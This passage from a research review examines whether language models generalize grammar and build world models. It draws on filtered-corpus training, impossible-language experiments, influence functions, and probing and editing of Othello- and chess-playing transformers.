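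This counts against an optimistic reading of Filtered Corpus Training, where word-based filters did little harm to the models' performance. The most likely explanation is that those filters left much more to learn from. A corpus stripped of "the goose is" still contains "goose" in all its other ordinary uses, whereas a model can learn about a wug only from a few inserted sentences. The wug models were also small, and their invented words were artificial tags rather than plausible English. Even so, a person who reads once that somebody "is painting herself" can tell which pronoun comes next, while some of these models still had difficulty after dozens of examples.

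Other failures concern long-distance dependencies, in which a question word belongs with a gap later in the sentence. Yang and colleagues cite a finding by Lan, Chemla and Katzir that language models miss known exceptions to the island rules. For example, "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" is bad, but many speakers accept "Who did he trust after seeing?", because the gap after "trust" permits the one after "seeing". Such exceptions make a good test because a learner that had only noticed that gaps do not follow "after seeing" would reject both sentences, while one with the real rule would have to know when the restriction does not apply.

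Yang and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Chang, Huang and others of models trained on 10 to 100 million words. Under stricter scoring, these models failed to acquire two kinds of island on which transformers score highly in PoSH-Bench. This disagreement is a reason to treat the island scores in the table with some caution, since they evidently depend on how the models are tested.

Dai and colleagues list three studies in which generalization fails for some constructions: Lan, Chemla and Katzir; Howitt and others (2024); and Zhou and others (2026). Yang and colleagues, however, count Howitt's study among the largely positive results on islands. Both descriptions could be right, because a model may judge several constructions correctly without having learned what they have in common, and a score on minimal pairs would not show whether it had.

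### Which deflationary claims survive

For models of this size, the retrieval claim is false as a general account of grammatical judgment. A transformer trained without any sentence whose subject contains a prepositional phrase still gets about 82 per cent of pairs right on agreement across such a phrase, so it is not copying a sentence of that kind from its training data. This assumes that the filter worked. Dai and colleagues, who reused the filters, expect that few such sentences got through but did not check by hand.

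The evidence against the surface-statistics claim is stronger in some cases than in others. Agreement with the nearest noun is ruled out, since it would give nearly the opposite of the observed answers. The 2021 study is also evidence against the idea that a model knows only which words precede "any", because the LSTMs had a shared internal category and used it in settings where they had never seen the word. But the claim remains viable for question formation, where counting short sequences works better than the transformer.

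If the coverage claim requires other instances of the same construction, the results from filters that remove whole configurations refute it, at least for agreement. None of these results contradict the claim if related constructions also count, though the wug experiment and the transformers' sharp drop in performance on "only" suggest that even related examples are often not enough. Question formation doesn't fit either version well, because the claim explains why a model fails when similar cases are missing, and on question formation the model did no better with thousands of the right examples in its training text.

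## Finding which remaining sentences teach the missing construction

When a model handles a construction that researchers removed from its corpus, the ability must come from other sentences in the corpus, from a preference built into that kind of network, or from both. To look for such sentences, researchers can either guess which ones matter, remove those as well and see whether the model gets worse, or use a program to estimate the effect of every sentence.

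### "A beautiful five days"

"A" does not normally go with a plural noun, but English speakers accept "a beautiful five days in Texas". Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, chose this construction because it is rare. Their search program found 2,448 examples in a corpus of 100 million tokens, or about one in 4,700 utterances. They removed these examples, repeated other sentences to keep the token count the same, and trained transformers with 97 million parameters.

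The test used 2,027 examples that people had rated as clearly acceptable and that did not occur in the corpus. The model had to score each one above four spoiled versions: "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days". A model that guessed would get all four comparisons right one time in sixteen, or 6.25 per cent. The score was

score(C) = (1/|C|) × log [ p(C | preceding words) / u(C) ]

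where C is the phrase, |C| is its length, p is the probability the model gives it after the preceding words, and u is the probability it would have if every word were drawn independently at its frequency in the corpus. Dividing by u matters because removing sentences makes some words rarer, and rarer words would lower the phrase's probability whatever the model had learned about the construction.

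| Model and training corpus | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Transformer, complete corpus | about 70 |
| Transformer, construction removed | 47 |
| Transformer, construction replaced by "five beautiful a days" | about 43 |
| Counts of two- or four-word sequences, complete corpus | 0 |

The third row is for a model trained on a corpus in which Misra and Mahowald rewrote the real examples in an order that English doesn't allow. The model scored 37 per cent on a matching test of this invented order, which it had seen over two thousand times. It did better on the real order, which it had never seen, presumably because the rest of the corpus supported that order and not the invented one.

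People who accept "a beautiful five days" reject "a blue five pencils", because blue describes each pencil, not the five together. The models trained without the construction also gave phrases like "a blue five pencils" lower scores, so they had learned more than a sequence of word classes.

Some examples of the construction may remain in the corpus after filtering. The first version of the search program caught only 29 of 49 examples that the researchers had found by hand, though the final version caught 17 of 18. To test the effect of missed examples, Misra and Mahowald replaced 300 of the real examples with an invented order. The models hardly learned it, which suggests that 300 missed examples have little effect. The check is good but not conclusive, because the same experiments show that the real order is easier to learn than an invented one, so 300 missed examples of the real order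 might have had a larger effect.

Misra and Mahowald had four guesses about what was teaching the construction, and they tested them by removing more text. The first was phrases such as "the beautiful five days", which a model might turn into the target construction by replacing "the" with "a". The second was phrases such as "a few days" and "a couple bottles", where "a" already goes with a plural. The third, which they tested together with the second, was sentences that treat a plural measurement as singular, such as "five miles is a long way to go". The fourth was that adjectives follow "a" or "an" 14.6 times as often as numerals do in this corpus, which might be enough to make a model rate "a beautiful five" above "a five beautiful". They removed 571,874 utterances to make the two equally common there, and as a control they removed the same number of tokens at random.

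Removing phrases like "the beautiful five days", which look most like the target, made almost no difference. Removing any one of the "a few days" type, the singular measurements or the excess of adjectives after "a" clearly lowered the scores, by more than the random removal did. Removing related constructions such as the singular measurements made unseen examples 36.5 per cent less likely on average. These figures are for scores, not accuracy, so we cannot tell from them how far below 47 per cent the models fell. Removing the related constructions had much less effect when the real examples stayed in the corpus.

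Two of these sources are facts about grammar, but the fourth is a surface statistic. Only removing the fourth clearly changed the scores of a model that just counts four-word sequences. The surface-statistics claim is therefore partly right about this construction, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the counting model never passed the test even with the real examples in its corpus.

### Rewriting the whole corpus

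Another possible reason the models did badly on "five beautiful a days" is that this order is hard for transformers to learn, whatever the rest of the corpus is like. Researchers can investigate this possibility by rewriting every sentence by the same rule, so that the whole corpus supports the new pattern.

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested a claim by Chomsky and others that language models learn humanly impossible languages as easily as possible ones. They trained GPT-2 models from scratch on altered versions of the same 100-million-word collection that Misra and Mahowald used. Some versions shuffled the words of each sentence, either at random, by a fixed order for each sentence length, or within small windows. Others reversed all or part of each sentence. A third group replaced the ending that marks a verb as singular or plural with a separate marker four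 words or four tokens after the verb. For example, "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" became "He clean his very messy bookshelf S". Linguists generally agree that no human language has a rule that counts words this way. The control for this group put the marker directly after the verb.

The models predicted randomly shuffled text worst, followed by text with fixed shuffles and then text shuffled within windows, where smaller windows were easier than larger ones. Reversed text was nearly as easy as its control. The counting languages differed very little from their control in overall perplexity, so Kallini and colleagues looked at how well the models predicted the marker. The models learned to expect it four words after the verb, but less well than right after the verb. Kallini and colleagues attribute the overall pattern to information locality, a preference for text in which the words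 that help predict each other are close together.

Some of these results are better evidence of a preference than others. A reversible rearrangement leaves the total information in a sentence unchanged, so a perfect predictor would do equally well before and after, and any gap is due to the learner. A new random order for every sentence, however, adds unpredictability that no learner could remove. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) similarly objects that the hard languages are simply more complex or random, and adds that the models learned several others almost as easily as English. Even the fixed shuffles have an ordinary source of difficulty, since the order depends on the length of the sentence, which a model that reads from left to right does not yet know.

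The counting languages are more interesting, but Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, found a flaw in the comparison. Linguists claim that human languages relate distant words through phrases and never through counting. The experiment compared a counting rule with a rule that put the marker next to the verb, so distance alone could explain the result. Hunter proposes a fairer control that puts the marker after the verb's object, however long the object is. The counting rule gives "He clean the bookshelf with glee S", and the phrase rule gives "He clean the bookshelf S with glee". If models learned the phrase rule more easily, that would be evidence of a preference for phrase structure, which the original experiment does not provide.

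Attempts to extend the work beyond English have produced conflicting results. In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 on parallel texts in twelve languages. Eleven of the languages had lower perplexity than all their shuffled or reversed versions throughout training. The exception was Italian, which had about the same perplexity as a version with neighbouring tokens swapped. Perplexity did not cleanly separate real from altered text across languages, however, since real Russian, Turkish and Arabic all had higher perplexity than English shuffled in windows of three.

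Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, tested six alterations in nine languages. The real language was easier in only 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would produce. It was easier than its locally shuffled version in eight of the nine languages, but easier than its fully reversed version in only two. They acknowledge that their training settings and their way of splitting text into tokens differed from those of the earlier studies and could have affected the results. They also report about 81 hours of computing at roughly an hour per model, which implies that they trained one model for each corpus, so some of the small differences could be due to chance.

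In the newest reply, *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that a fixed shuffle raised perplexity less in larger models: by 58 per cent in GPT-2, 37 per cent in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and 17 per cent in a Qwen model with 14 billion. But the Llama and Qwen models had trained on 9 trillion and 18 trillion tokens of other text before they saw any shuffled sentences. They may have learned to unscramble a language they knew rather than learned a scrambled language from scratch. The result is therefore weak evidence about how easily large models would learn a shuffled language if they started from random parameters.

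Some participants in this debate now care less about the yes-or-no question. Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, call the evidence from one of the later studies more mixed and regard both matches and mismatches with human languages as useful for identifying a learner's biases. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), whose authors also worked on the 2024 study, takes the same position. It adds that people in a 2003 experiment learned an impossible variant of Italian about as accurately and quickly as real Italian. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) objects that the ranking of languages is arbitrary, since nobody has a theory of what makes one language more impossible than another.

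Small transformers seem to mildly prefer keeping related words close together, but nobody has shown that they prefer rules based on phrases to rules based on counting. The preference for closeness doesn't explain why they have trouble with "five beautiful a days", because its words are just as close together as those in the real phrase. The more likely explanation is that other English sentences support the real order.

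### Scoring every sentence

Misra and Mahowald could test only the sources they thought of. An influence function needs no such guess. It estimates how some measure of a model's behaviour would change if one sentence had been missing from the training data:

f(θ̂₋ᵢ) − f(θ̂) ≈ (1/N) qᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

θ̂ is the trained model's parameters, and θ̂₋ᵢ is the parameters it would have had without sentence i. The function f measures the behaviour of interest, and N is the number of training sentences. The gradient gᵢ is how the prediction error on sentence i changes as each parameter changes, and q is the corresponding gradient for f. The superscript T means that the two lists of numbers are multiplied entry by entry and the results added. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training error curves around the trained parameters. Its inverse accounts for parameters moving further in directions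 where the error is nearly flat.

For example, suppose that a model has one parameter, f is its error on a grammar test, N is 100, H is 2, q is −3 and gᵢ is −4. The estimate is (1/100) × (−3) × (1/2) × (−4), or 0.06, so the test error would be about 0.06 higher without the sentence. The sentence helped because its gradient and the test's are both negative, so raising the parameter would reduce both errors. If the gradients had opposite signs, the sentence would have increased the test error.

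Dai and colleagues applied this to the fifteen phenomena of Filtered Corpus Training, using five transformers with 67 million parameters each. Their f had to change smoothly with the parameters, which accuracy does not, because it counts each pair as either right or wrong. They used the loss −log σ(m), where m is the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. This loss is large when the model gives the ungrammatical sentence a higher probability and close to zero when it gives the grammatical one a much higher probability, so the search concentrates on pairs the model gets wrong or only narrowly gets right.

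The model has 67 million parameters, so H would have 67 million rows and as many columns, far too many to invert. Dai and colleagues used an approximation instead. They also adjusted each score for the size of the sentence's gradient, which keeps a few unusual sentences from dominating the ranking. The formula assumes a simpler kind of model than a neural network, and its scores do not reliably predict what retraining would do, so they checked the rankings by retraining. For each phenomenon, they removed the 60,000 highest-ranked sentences that did not match its filter. They ranked the sentences using one set of minimal pairs and measured accuracy on another.

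Accuracy fell by 3.2 to 44.4 points more than it did when matched random sentences were removed, with a median difference of about 12 points. The table gives accuracy in per cent for six of the phenomena, including the two extremes and the median case (agreement across a relative clause). The column for shared words gives accuracy after removing the 60,000 sentences whose vocabulary best matched the test pairs.

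| Phenomenon | Nothing removed | Random sentences removed | Sentences with shared words removed | Influential sentences removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular and irregular plurals | 92.6 | 93.1 | 93.0 | 89.9 |
| Agreement across a prepositional phrase | 90.1 | 90.1 | 90.0 | 80.4 |
| Agreement across a relative clause | 73.6 | 76.5 | 78.2 | 64.2 |
| "Ever" after "only" | 81.9 | 83.9 | 82.4 | 42.0 |
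| "Ever" in questions | 31.0 | 33.0 | 22.8 | 3.7 |
| Reflexive at the front of a sentence | 55.4 | 50.7 | 58.7 | 6.3 |

Five of the fifteen phenomena ended below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A score of 6.3 means the model picks the wrong sentence nearly every time. Removing the 60,000 sentences that most favour the right answer leaves a corpus leaning towards the wrong one, so part of the biggest losses probably comes from this bias rather than from losing sentences that teach the phenomenon. Dai and colleagues suggest that, for poorly learned phenomena, the removal may only shift preferences tied to the test's sentence templates.

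For agreement across a prepositional phrase, removing 60,000 examples of the construction itself left accuracy at 90.0 per cent, whereas removing the 60,000 influential sentences of other kinds lowered it to 80.4 per cent. Direct evidence may still be useful, because the removed examples were only 13 per cent of it. But when Dai and colleagues ranked all sentences together, direct evidence made up at most 34 per cent of the 60,000 most influential sentences for any phenomenon.

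They then compared the influential sentences with the tests and found that shared structure mattered more than shared words. On a standard measure of word overlap, the influential sentences scored only 1.15 to 1.33 times as high as the random group. Each filter consists of conditions that a sentence must meet, and the influential sentences met the structural ones at a median of 4.7 times the random group's rate. For example, one test pair ends "who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves". An influential sentence for that phenomenon, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", also has a reflexive that agrees with its subject, but no relative clause between the two.

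Two phenomena of the same grammatical type shared an average of 11.7 per cent of their influential sentences, against 5.8 per cent for phenomena of different types. Removing the influential sentences for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on others of its type by an average of 2.2 points, and on phenomena of other types by 0.4. If these sentences were just good for training in general, removing them should have lowered accuracy about equally on all phenomena.

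The structural figure of 4.7 covers only eleven phenomena. It leaves out both kinds of agreement across intervening words, because any sentence that met the structural condition there already counted as direct evidence. For three of the eleven, the "structural" condition is just the presence of "only", a negation or a final question mark. Some of the influential sentences are also examples of the phenomenon itself that the filter missed. For instance, "those products" counted as indirect evidence for agreement between determiners and nouns because "products" was not on the filter's word list.

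Dai and colleagues' study has a more serious gap for anyone who wants to know how a model learns a construction it has never seen. They computed influence on models trained on the direct evidence, and when they retrained without the influential sentences, they left the rest of the direct evidence in the corpus. The sentences that help such a model may not be the ones that teach a model with no direct evidence. Misra and Mahowald removed both direct and indirect evidence, but for only one construction.

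Dai and colleagues list other limits. Influence scores can miss groups of redundant sentences, because removing any one has no effect while the others remain. They tried a cutoff other than 60,000 for only two phenomena. They also used only one small network architecture and one corpus, English Wikipedia, and they warn that the kinds of sentences that help may change in larger models.

### Whether indirect evidence rescues the coverage claim

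The coverage claim requires closely similar cases in the training data, and Dai and colleagues have identified 60,000 candidates for each phenomenon. A defender of the claim can therefore argue that deleting a construction was never a fair test, because the remaining sentences still provided evidence for it.

That is true, but a learner of rules needs evidence too, so both accounts predict that removing some sentences will make a model worse. They differ over what makes a sentence useful. Removing the sentences with the most shared words usually did little harm, so the similarity that matters must be mostly of another kind, and the best candidate is grammatical structure. But the surface-statistics claim was that models do not represent structure, so anyone who defends the coverage claim by appealing to structurally similar sentences can no longer hold the surface-statistics claim for the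 same behaviour.

The measure of word overlap ignores word order, so it cannot rule out that a model's success comes from statistics about short sequences or about which kinds of word follow which. Misra and Mahowald found that one such statistic, the frequency of adjectives after "a", affects the results, and I expect there are others. But anyone who attributes the success to these statistics still has to explain why a model that counts four-word sequences fails on "a beautiful five days" every time, while a transformer trained without a known example passes nearly half the tests.

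The coverage claim is stronger when researchers specify in advance which cases are similar. Chang, Park and colleagues define similarity by swapping fragments, and their definition applies loosely here. "The" and "a" occur in many of the same contexts, so the obvious way for a model to reach "a beautiful five days" is to replace "the" with "a" in "the beautiful five days". Misra and Mahowald removed phrases like "the beautiful five days" from the training data, and the scores barely changed. The same replacement would also turn "the five days" into "a five days", one of the wrong answers the model had to reject.

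The sentences that did matter included ones like "five miles is a long way to go". This shares only the words "five" and "a" with "a beautiful five days", and in a different order. A defender can still call the two closely similar, but the important similarity is grammatical, since both treat a plural measurement as a single thing.

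## Transformers trained only on game moves

A grammar test shows which sentence a model prefers but little about how the model computes that preference. Linguists disagree about what a correct internal representation of a sentence would contain, so researchers have no agreed standard for judging a model's representation. In a board game, the moves played so far determine the position exactly, so researchers can train a model only on lists of moves and then check whether it tracks the board. If it does, and uses the tracked position to predict moves, it has a small world model, which is an internal representation of the situation that text or moves describe. According to the surface-statistics claim, language models have no world models.

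### Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. Four discs, two black and two white, start in the centre, and Black moves first. A player must place a disc so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in an unbroken straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A player with no such move misses a turn, and the game ends when neither player can move. Because a disc can change colour many times, working out who owns a square late in the game may require knowing most of the earlier moves.

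Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on Othello games written as lists of squares. The vocabulary had 60 words, one for each square except the four in the centre, and each word was initially represented by a random list of numbers. Nothing in the input showed that C4 is next to B4, that discs have colours, or that there is a board. The model has eight layers, or successive stages of computation, and each layer produces 512 numbers, called activations, for every move so far. A probe takes these activations as input.

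A program generated the main corpus, 20 million games of random legal moves. A much smaller corpus came from human championships. Li and colleagues gave the trained models partial games they had not seen and checked whether each model's top prediction for the next move was legal.

| Training data | Number of games | Illegal first choices (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained network) | 0 | 93.29 |
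| Championship games | about 112,000 | 5.17 |
| Random games | 20 million | 0.01 |
| Random games, none opening with C5 | 20 million | 0.02 |

The last row is a filtered-corpus test. Every game of Othello opens with C5, D6, E3 or F4, so leaving out C5 removes a quarter of all possible games. Li and colleagues describe the test games as sequences the model had never seen. Even if a quarter of them opened with C5 and those games produced every error, their error rate would be only 0.08 per cent. Leakage is also unlikely to be a problem, since a program can check the first move of every game.

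The filter does not remove every position that follows C5 because, as Li and colleagues point out, different orders of moves can lead to the same board. The model may therefore have trained on some of these positions, reached through other moves. But it receives only moves, so to benefit from the overlap it would have to treat two different lists of moves as equivalent, which a model that only retrieves stored lists cannot do.

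Othello-GPT also seems too small to play by retrieving memorized games. Morris and colleagues estimated that models can store 3.6 bits per parameter, so its 25 million parameters could hold about 90 million bits. If each move is a choice among eight legal moves, recording it takes three bits, and 20 million games of 60 moves would need about 3.6 billion bits, roughly 40 times the model's capacity.

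Simple associations between squares would not be enough either. After Black opens with C5, Black has discs on C5, D5, E5 and D4, and White has only E4. Fourteen empty squares touch a disc, but White can legally play on only three, C4, C6 and E6. A model that had learned only that moves tend to be next to occupied squares would often choose one of the other eleven.

The championship model's higher error rate is difficult to interpret because its corpus was less than a hundredth the size of the other one and came from players who were trying to win. Experts avoid bad moves as well as illegal ones, so a model trained on their games gets little information about which moves are illegal and which are only bad.

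### Reading the board from the activations

A model could have a low error rate without tracking the board, so Li and colleagues trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe, which can only take a weighted sum of the activations, misclassified more than 20 per cent of squares at every layer. A more flexible probe, with one hidden layer, misclassified only 1.7 per cent at the seventh layer. On an untrained network the flexible probe misclassified 26 per cent, so it could not reconstruct the board that accurately by itself from traces of the moves.

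Because the linear probes failed, a sceptic could say that a network with such entangled internal states has not really learned to represent the board, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the probes had been trained to detect the wrong property. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players under the same rules, so the relevant property is whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. When linear probes were trained to label squares "mine", "yours" or "empty", the best accuracy rose from 75 per cent to 99.6 per cent.

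Labelling discs by colour gives the same information as labelling them "mine" or "yours", once one knows whose turn it is. But a disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's, and no weighted sum of the mine/yours label and the turn gives its colour. This explains why linear probes for colour did so badly on a model with an almost perfect record of the board.

Even a very accurate probe may find information the model does not use. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained Othello models with between one and eight layers. The smallest, with a single layer, still chose legal moves about 95 per cent of the time. Linear probes could read much of the board from one-layer models, but changing that information did not change the predicted moves to match, as it did in a four-layer model. A model can therefore play legally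 most of the time without using the record of the board that it carries.

### Changing one square

Researchers can test whether a model uses its record by editing the record and leaving the list of moves alone. In the position after C5, White can play E6 because the black disc on E5 lies between E6 and White's disc on E4. A researcher could alter the activations until the probe's output for E5 changes from black to white, with its output for every other square unchanged.

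On the edited board, E6 is illegal because it no longer has a black disc to trap. B5 becomes legal because it would trap the black discs on C5 and D5 against the new white disc on E5, and C3 becomes legal because it would trap the one on D4. C4 and C6 remain legal. If the model uses its record of the board, its four most probable moves should now be B5, C3, C4 and C6. Otherwise, E6 should stay probable, and the edit should not make B5 or C3 more probable.

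No game contains this position, because Black's first move always leaves White with one disc and the edited board has two. The model therefore cannot have learned these four replies from a game that contained it.

Li and colleagues made 2,000 edits to single squares, half producing boards that legal play can reach and half producing boards that it cannot. They adjusted the activations step by step:

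x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here x is the list of activations, L is the probe's error when the edited board is treated as correct, and α is the step size. They repeated the edit at successive layers because the next layer partly undid it by drawing on activations from before the change. Nanda and colleagues used a simpler method, adding the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations at each layer.

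Both groups compared the model's top N moves with the N legal moves on the edited board. They counted one error for each illegal move in the model's list and one for each legal move missing from it. In the example, a model whose top four moves were C3, C4, C6 and E6 would have two errors, because E6 is illegal and B5 is missing.

| Edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
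|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: change colour, reachable board | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues: change colour, unreachable board | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues: change colour | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues: erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

These edits are strong evidence that Othello-GPT uses its internal representation of the board to predict moves. When an edit changes a disc's colour, the edited square stays occupied, so it is never a legal move. The predictions change for other squares, in line with the rules of Othello, which would be unlikely if the edits merely made particular moves more or less probable.

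However, the model may not rely only on its representation of the board to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the model sometimes computed the right legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes first read the whole board correctly. This became more common towards the end, perhaps because simpler cues are enough when few squares are empty. Edits still worked in these endgames, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the model probably combines the board with some shortcuts.

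The late game is also where Othello-GPT is least reliable. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) sums the probability the model gives to all illegal moves and finds that the total rises during the game, reaching 7.1 per cent at move 58. This is compatible with the 0.01 per cent error rate, which counts only the model's first choice. Sampling moves from the model's probabilities would produce illegal ones more often than that rate suggests.

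### Chess and larger language models

Li and colleagues took their idea from a 2021 study of chess by Toshniwal and others, who trained transformers on lists of moves. The models predicted legal moves accurately, and their predictions suggested that they tracked the pieces. They did much worse without access to all the earlier moves, as one would expect if recent moves alone are not enough to determine the position.

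*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) added probes and edits to test whether the Othello result depended on random games. Earlier attempts to edit the Othello model trained on championship games had worked poorly, and Karvonen suspected that it had been trained on too few games. He therefore trained chess models on 16 million games between people on Lichess. The larger model had 50 million parameters and predicted one character of chess notation at a time. Its moves were legal 99.8 per cent of the time, and it won 64 per cent of its games against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish. In a sample of 100 of its games, every game had diverged from all the training games by the tenth turn.

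A linear probe identified what was on a square, out of 13 possibilities, 99.6 per cent of the time, compared with 74.7 per cent for an untrained network. Karvonen then deleted from the activations a piece that the model was about to move. This raised the share of the model's moves that were legal on a board without that piece from 40.5 to 92 per cent. Before the edit, most of the illegal moves were attempts to move the missing piece. The edit was less precise than in Othello and also distorted the model's representation of some other pieces, but the result shows that a model can learn a usable representation of the board without training on random games.

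Karvonen's model also learned to represent the players' skill. A probe distinguished games between players rated below 1550 from games between players rated above 2050 with 90.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 69.3 per cent for the untrained network. When Karvonen started games with 20 random moves, the model won 16.7 per cent of them, and adding a direction for high skill to its activations raised this to 43.2 per cent. He argues that the random moves resembled weak play, so the model predicted weak moves to follow.

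*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) reports the most sceptical recent result. Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 chess models, the best of which chose legal moves 99.98 per cent of the time in ordinary test games. They then had a program play against each model, always choosing the legal move after which an illegal reply was most probable. All 24 models made illegal moves against it, and most did so in nearly every game. One model trained on 16 million Lichess games made an illegal move in a little under 40 per cent of games that began with familiar openings, and in 86 per cent of those that began with 60 random moves. Many of the models also became unreliable as soon as a game went past 150 moves, the maximum length in their training data.

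Balogh and Jelasity also conclude that the boards their probes recovered had no causal role in most of the models' predictions. When the models with the most training data made an illegal move, the probe had usually recovered the board accurately enough to show that the move was illegal. This seems to contradict Karvonen, but Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer. Hazineh and colleagues had found that editing the last two layers of Othello-GPT did not affect its moves, even though probes were as accurate there as in any other layer, perhaps because the model had already used the board by then. The chess models could therefore still use a board representation in an earlier layer. The choice of layer does not as easily explain the illegal moves, which show that these models follow the rules of chess much less reliably than their scores on ordinary games suggest.

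In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the Othello experiment with seven language models, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. When trained on the full set of random games, the models had error rates below 0.1 per cent. Yuan and Søgaard also compared the board features that different models had learned and found them very similar. They report an accuracy of up to 99 per cent for this comparison in the abstract, but the highest alignment score in their table is 97.2.

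The seven models agree, so the original finding is unlikely to be a quirk of one network. Their agreement is less useful as a controlled-corpus test, because web text contains plenty of writing about Othello, and a model pretrained on such text may already have information about the board.

### A board made of local rules

In 2024, Jennifer Lin and others argued that Othello-GPT works out the state of the board using a "bag of heuristics", many rules that each apply to a small part of the board. One neuron, a single unit within a layer, roughly follows the rule that if A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 belong to the opponent. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct it. Because it applies only to those squares, the model appears to have learned many separate versions, whereas a person who learns how to trap discs can do it anywhere on the board.

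Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tested this idea on a larger scale. They fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to the activity of each neuron. In the sixth layer, the trees described 913 of the 2,048 neurons well.

They then picked a square and a pattern of discs that makes it a legal move, such as a particular diagonal, and switched off the neurons whose trees matched the pattern. When that pattern made the move legal, the move's probability fell below a hundredth of its original value 7.7 per cent of the time, compared with 0.76 per cent when a different pattern made it legal. These figures exclude the squares next to the centre, where the results were weaker. The neurons evidently do what their trees describe, but most moves kept at least a hundredth of their probability without them,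 so the model must have other ways of identifying legal moves.

This result weakens the case for a world model if a world model has to use one general procedure. Mitchell (2025), in *Evidence For (and Against) Emergent World Models in LLM*, counts bags of heuristics as evidence against the view that these abilities come from human-like internal models, and she points out that nobody has defined "world model" rigorously. But in Othello-GPT, many of the rules help build a record of the board, and others use that record to find legal moves. Editing the record changes the model's moves, regardless of how the model built the record.

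The network's design also makes a general procedure difficult. A person updates the board after each move, but Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need about as many layers as moves to do the same. Othello-GPT has eight layers for games of up to 60 moves, so it has to compute the current position in a few steps, from the whole list of moves at once. A large set of local rules that correct one another may be a sensible way to do this.

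There is also some evidence of more general structure. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) note that squares and colours are separate concepts, a distinction that unrelated probes for each square do not capture. They find that the directions for different squares share structure.

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained models on two games at a time. In one variant of Othello, a move flips only the two outermost trapped discs, so the same list of moves can lead to a different board. The models represented both boards in nearly the same way. Directions from a probe trained on standard Othello worked almost as well for editing a model's representation of the variant's board as directions from the variant's own probe. Where the games differed, a small group of components in the middle layers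 determined which rules the model applied, and adjusting these components could switch the model from one game to the other.

Another pair of games had the same rules, but one used scrambled names for the squares. The two sets of probe directions looked unrelated, with a similarity of 0.03 on a scale where 1 is identical. After a single rotation at each layer, their similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions treated the same way. Chawla and colleagues conclude that the model learned abstract structure that does not depend on the names. However, scrambling the names changes only the labels in the co-occurrence statistics, so a model that learned only those statistics might also end up with two matching sets of directions. The variant with different flipping rules is therefore the better test.

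### From board games to ordinary text

A deflationist can accept all the findings about Othello-GPT and still deny that they matter for language. In Othello, the moves alone determine the position, whereas a news report leaves out most of the situation it describes, and the reader has to supply the rest from general knowledge. Othello's "words" are also tied unusually closely to the board, since each one names a square.

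The training task also rewards tracking the board. In a corpus of random legal moves, the only thing to learn is which moves are legal, and that depends on the board. Othello-GPT made about a billion such predictions in each pass through its corpus, for a game whose rules fit in a paragraph. In ordinary text, many words can be predicted from grammar or a stock phrase, so training rewards a model much less for tracking facts such as who is in which room.

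Karvonen's result on player skill is a partial answer. The moves of a chess game do not determine how strong the players are, yet the model estimated their strength, apparently because the estimate improved its predictions. This is closer to what readers do when they infer something a text leaves unstated. But player skill is one quantity in one game, and Mitchell's judgement that the evidence for world models comes from narrow domains still applies to all these experiments.

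In those domains, the retrieval claim fails. Othello-GPT could store only a small fraction of its training games, and it made legal moves after an opening that never appeared in them.

The surface-statistics claim also fails for Othello-GPT, and more clearly than it did for grammar, because the edits show that the model uses a record of the board. The claim may still be true of the one-layer models, so a high rate of legal moves is not enough to infer a world model. The edits also undermine one assumption behind Bender and Koller's thesis about meaning, that a learner with access only to form would have to memorize pairs of message and reply. They do not refute the thesis itself, since nobody means anything by a randomly generated move.

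Whether the model's success on games that open with C5 refutes the coverage claim depends on how one defines a similar case. Under Chang, Park and colleagues' definition, it would if a fragment includes its position in the sequence, because C5 never came first in the filtered corpus and so no chain of swaps leads to such a game. But C5 occurred later in many training games, and a defender of the claim can reasonably say that those cases were similar enough.

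The chess results support the coverage claim more strongly, because the models were much less reliable after random openings and in games longer than any in their training data. The version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games has a related fault. Cao and colleagues report that Vafa and others found it can accept a move after one sequence and reject it after another that leads to the same board.

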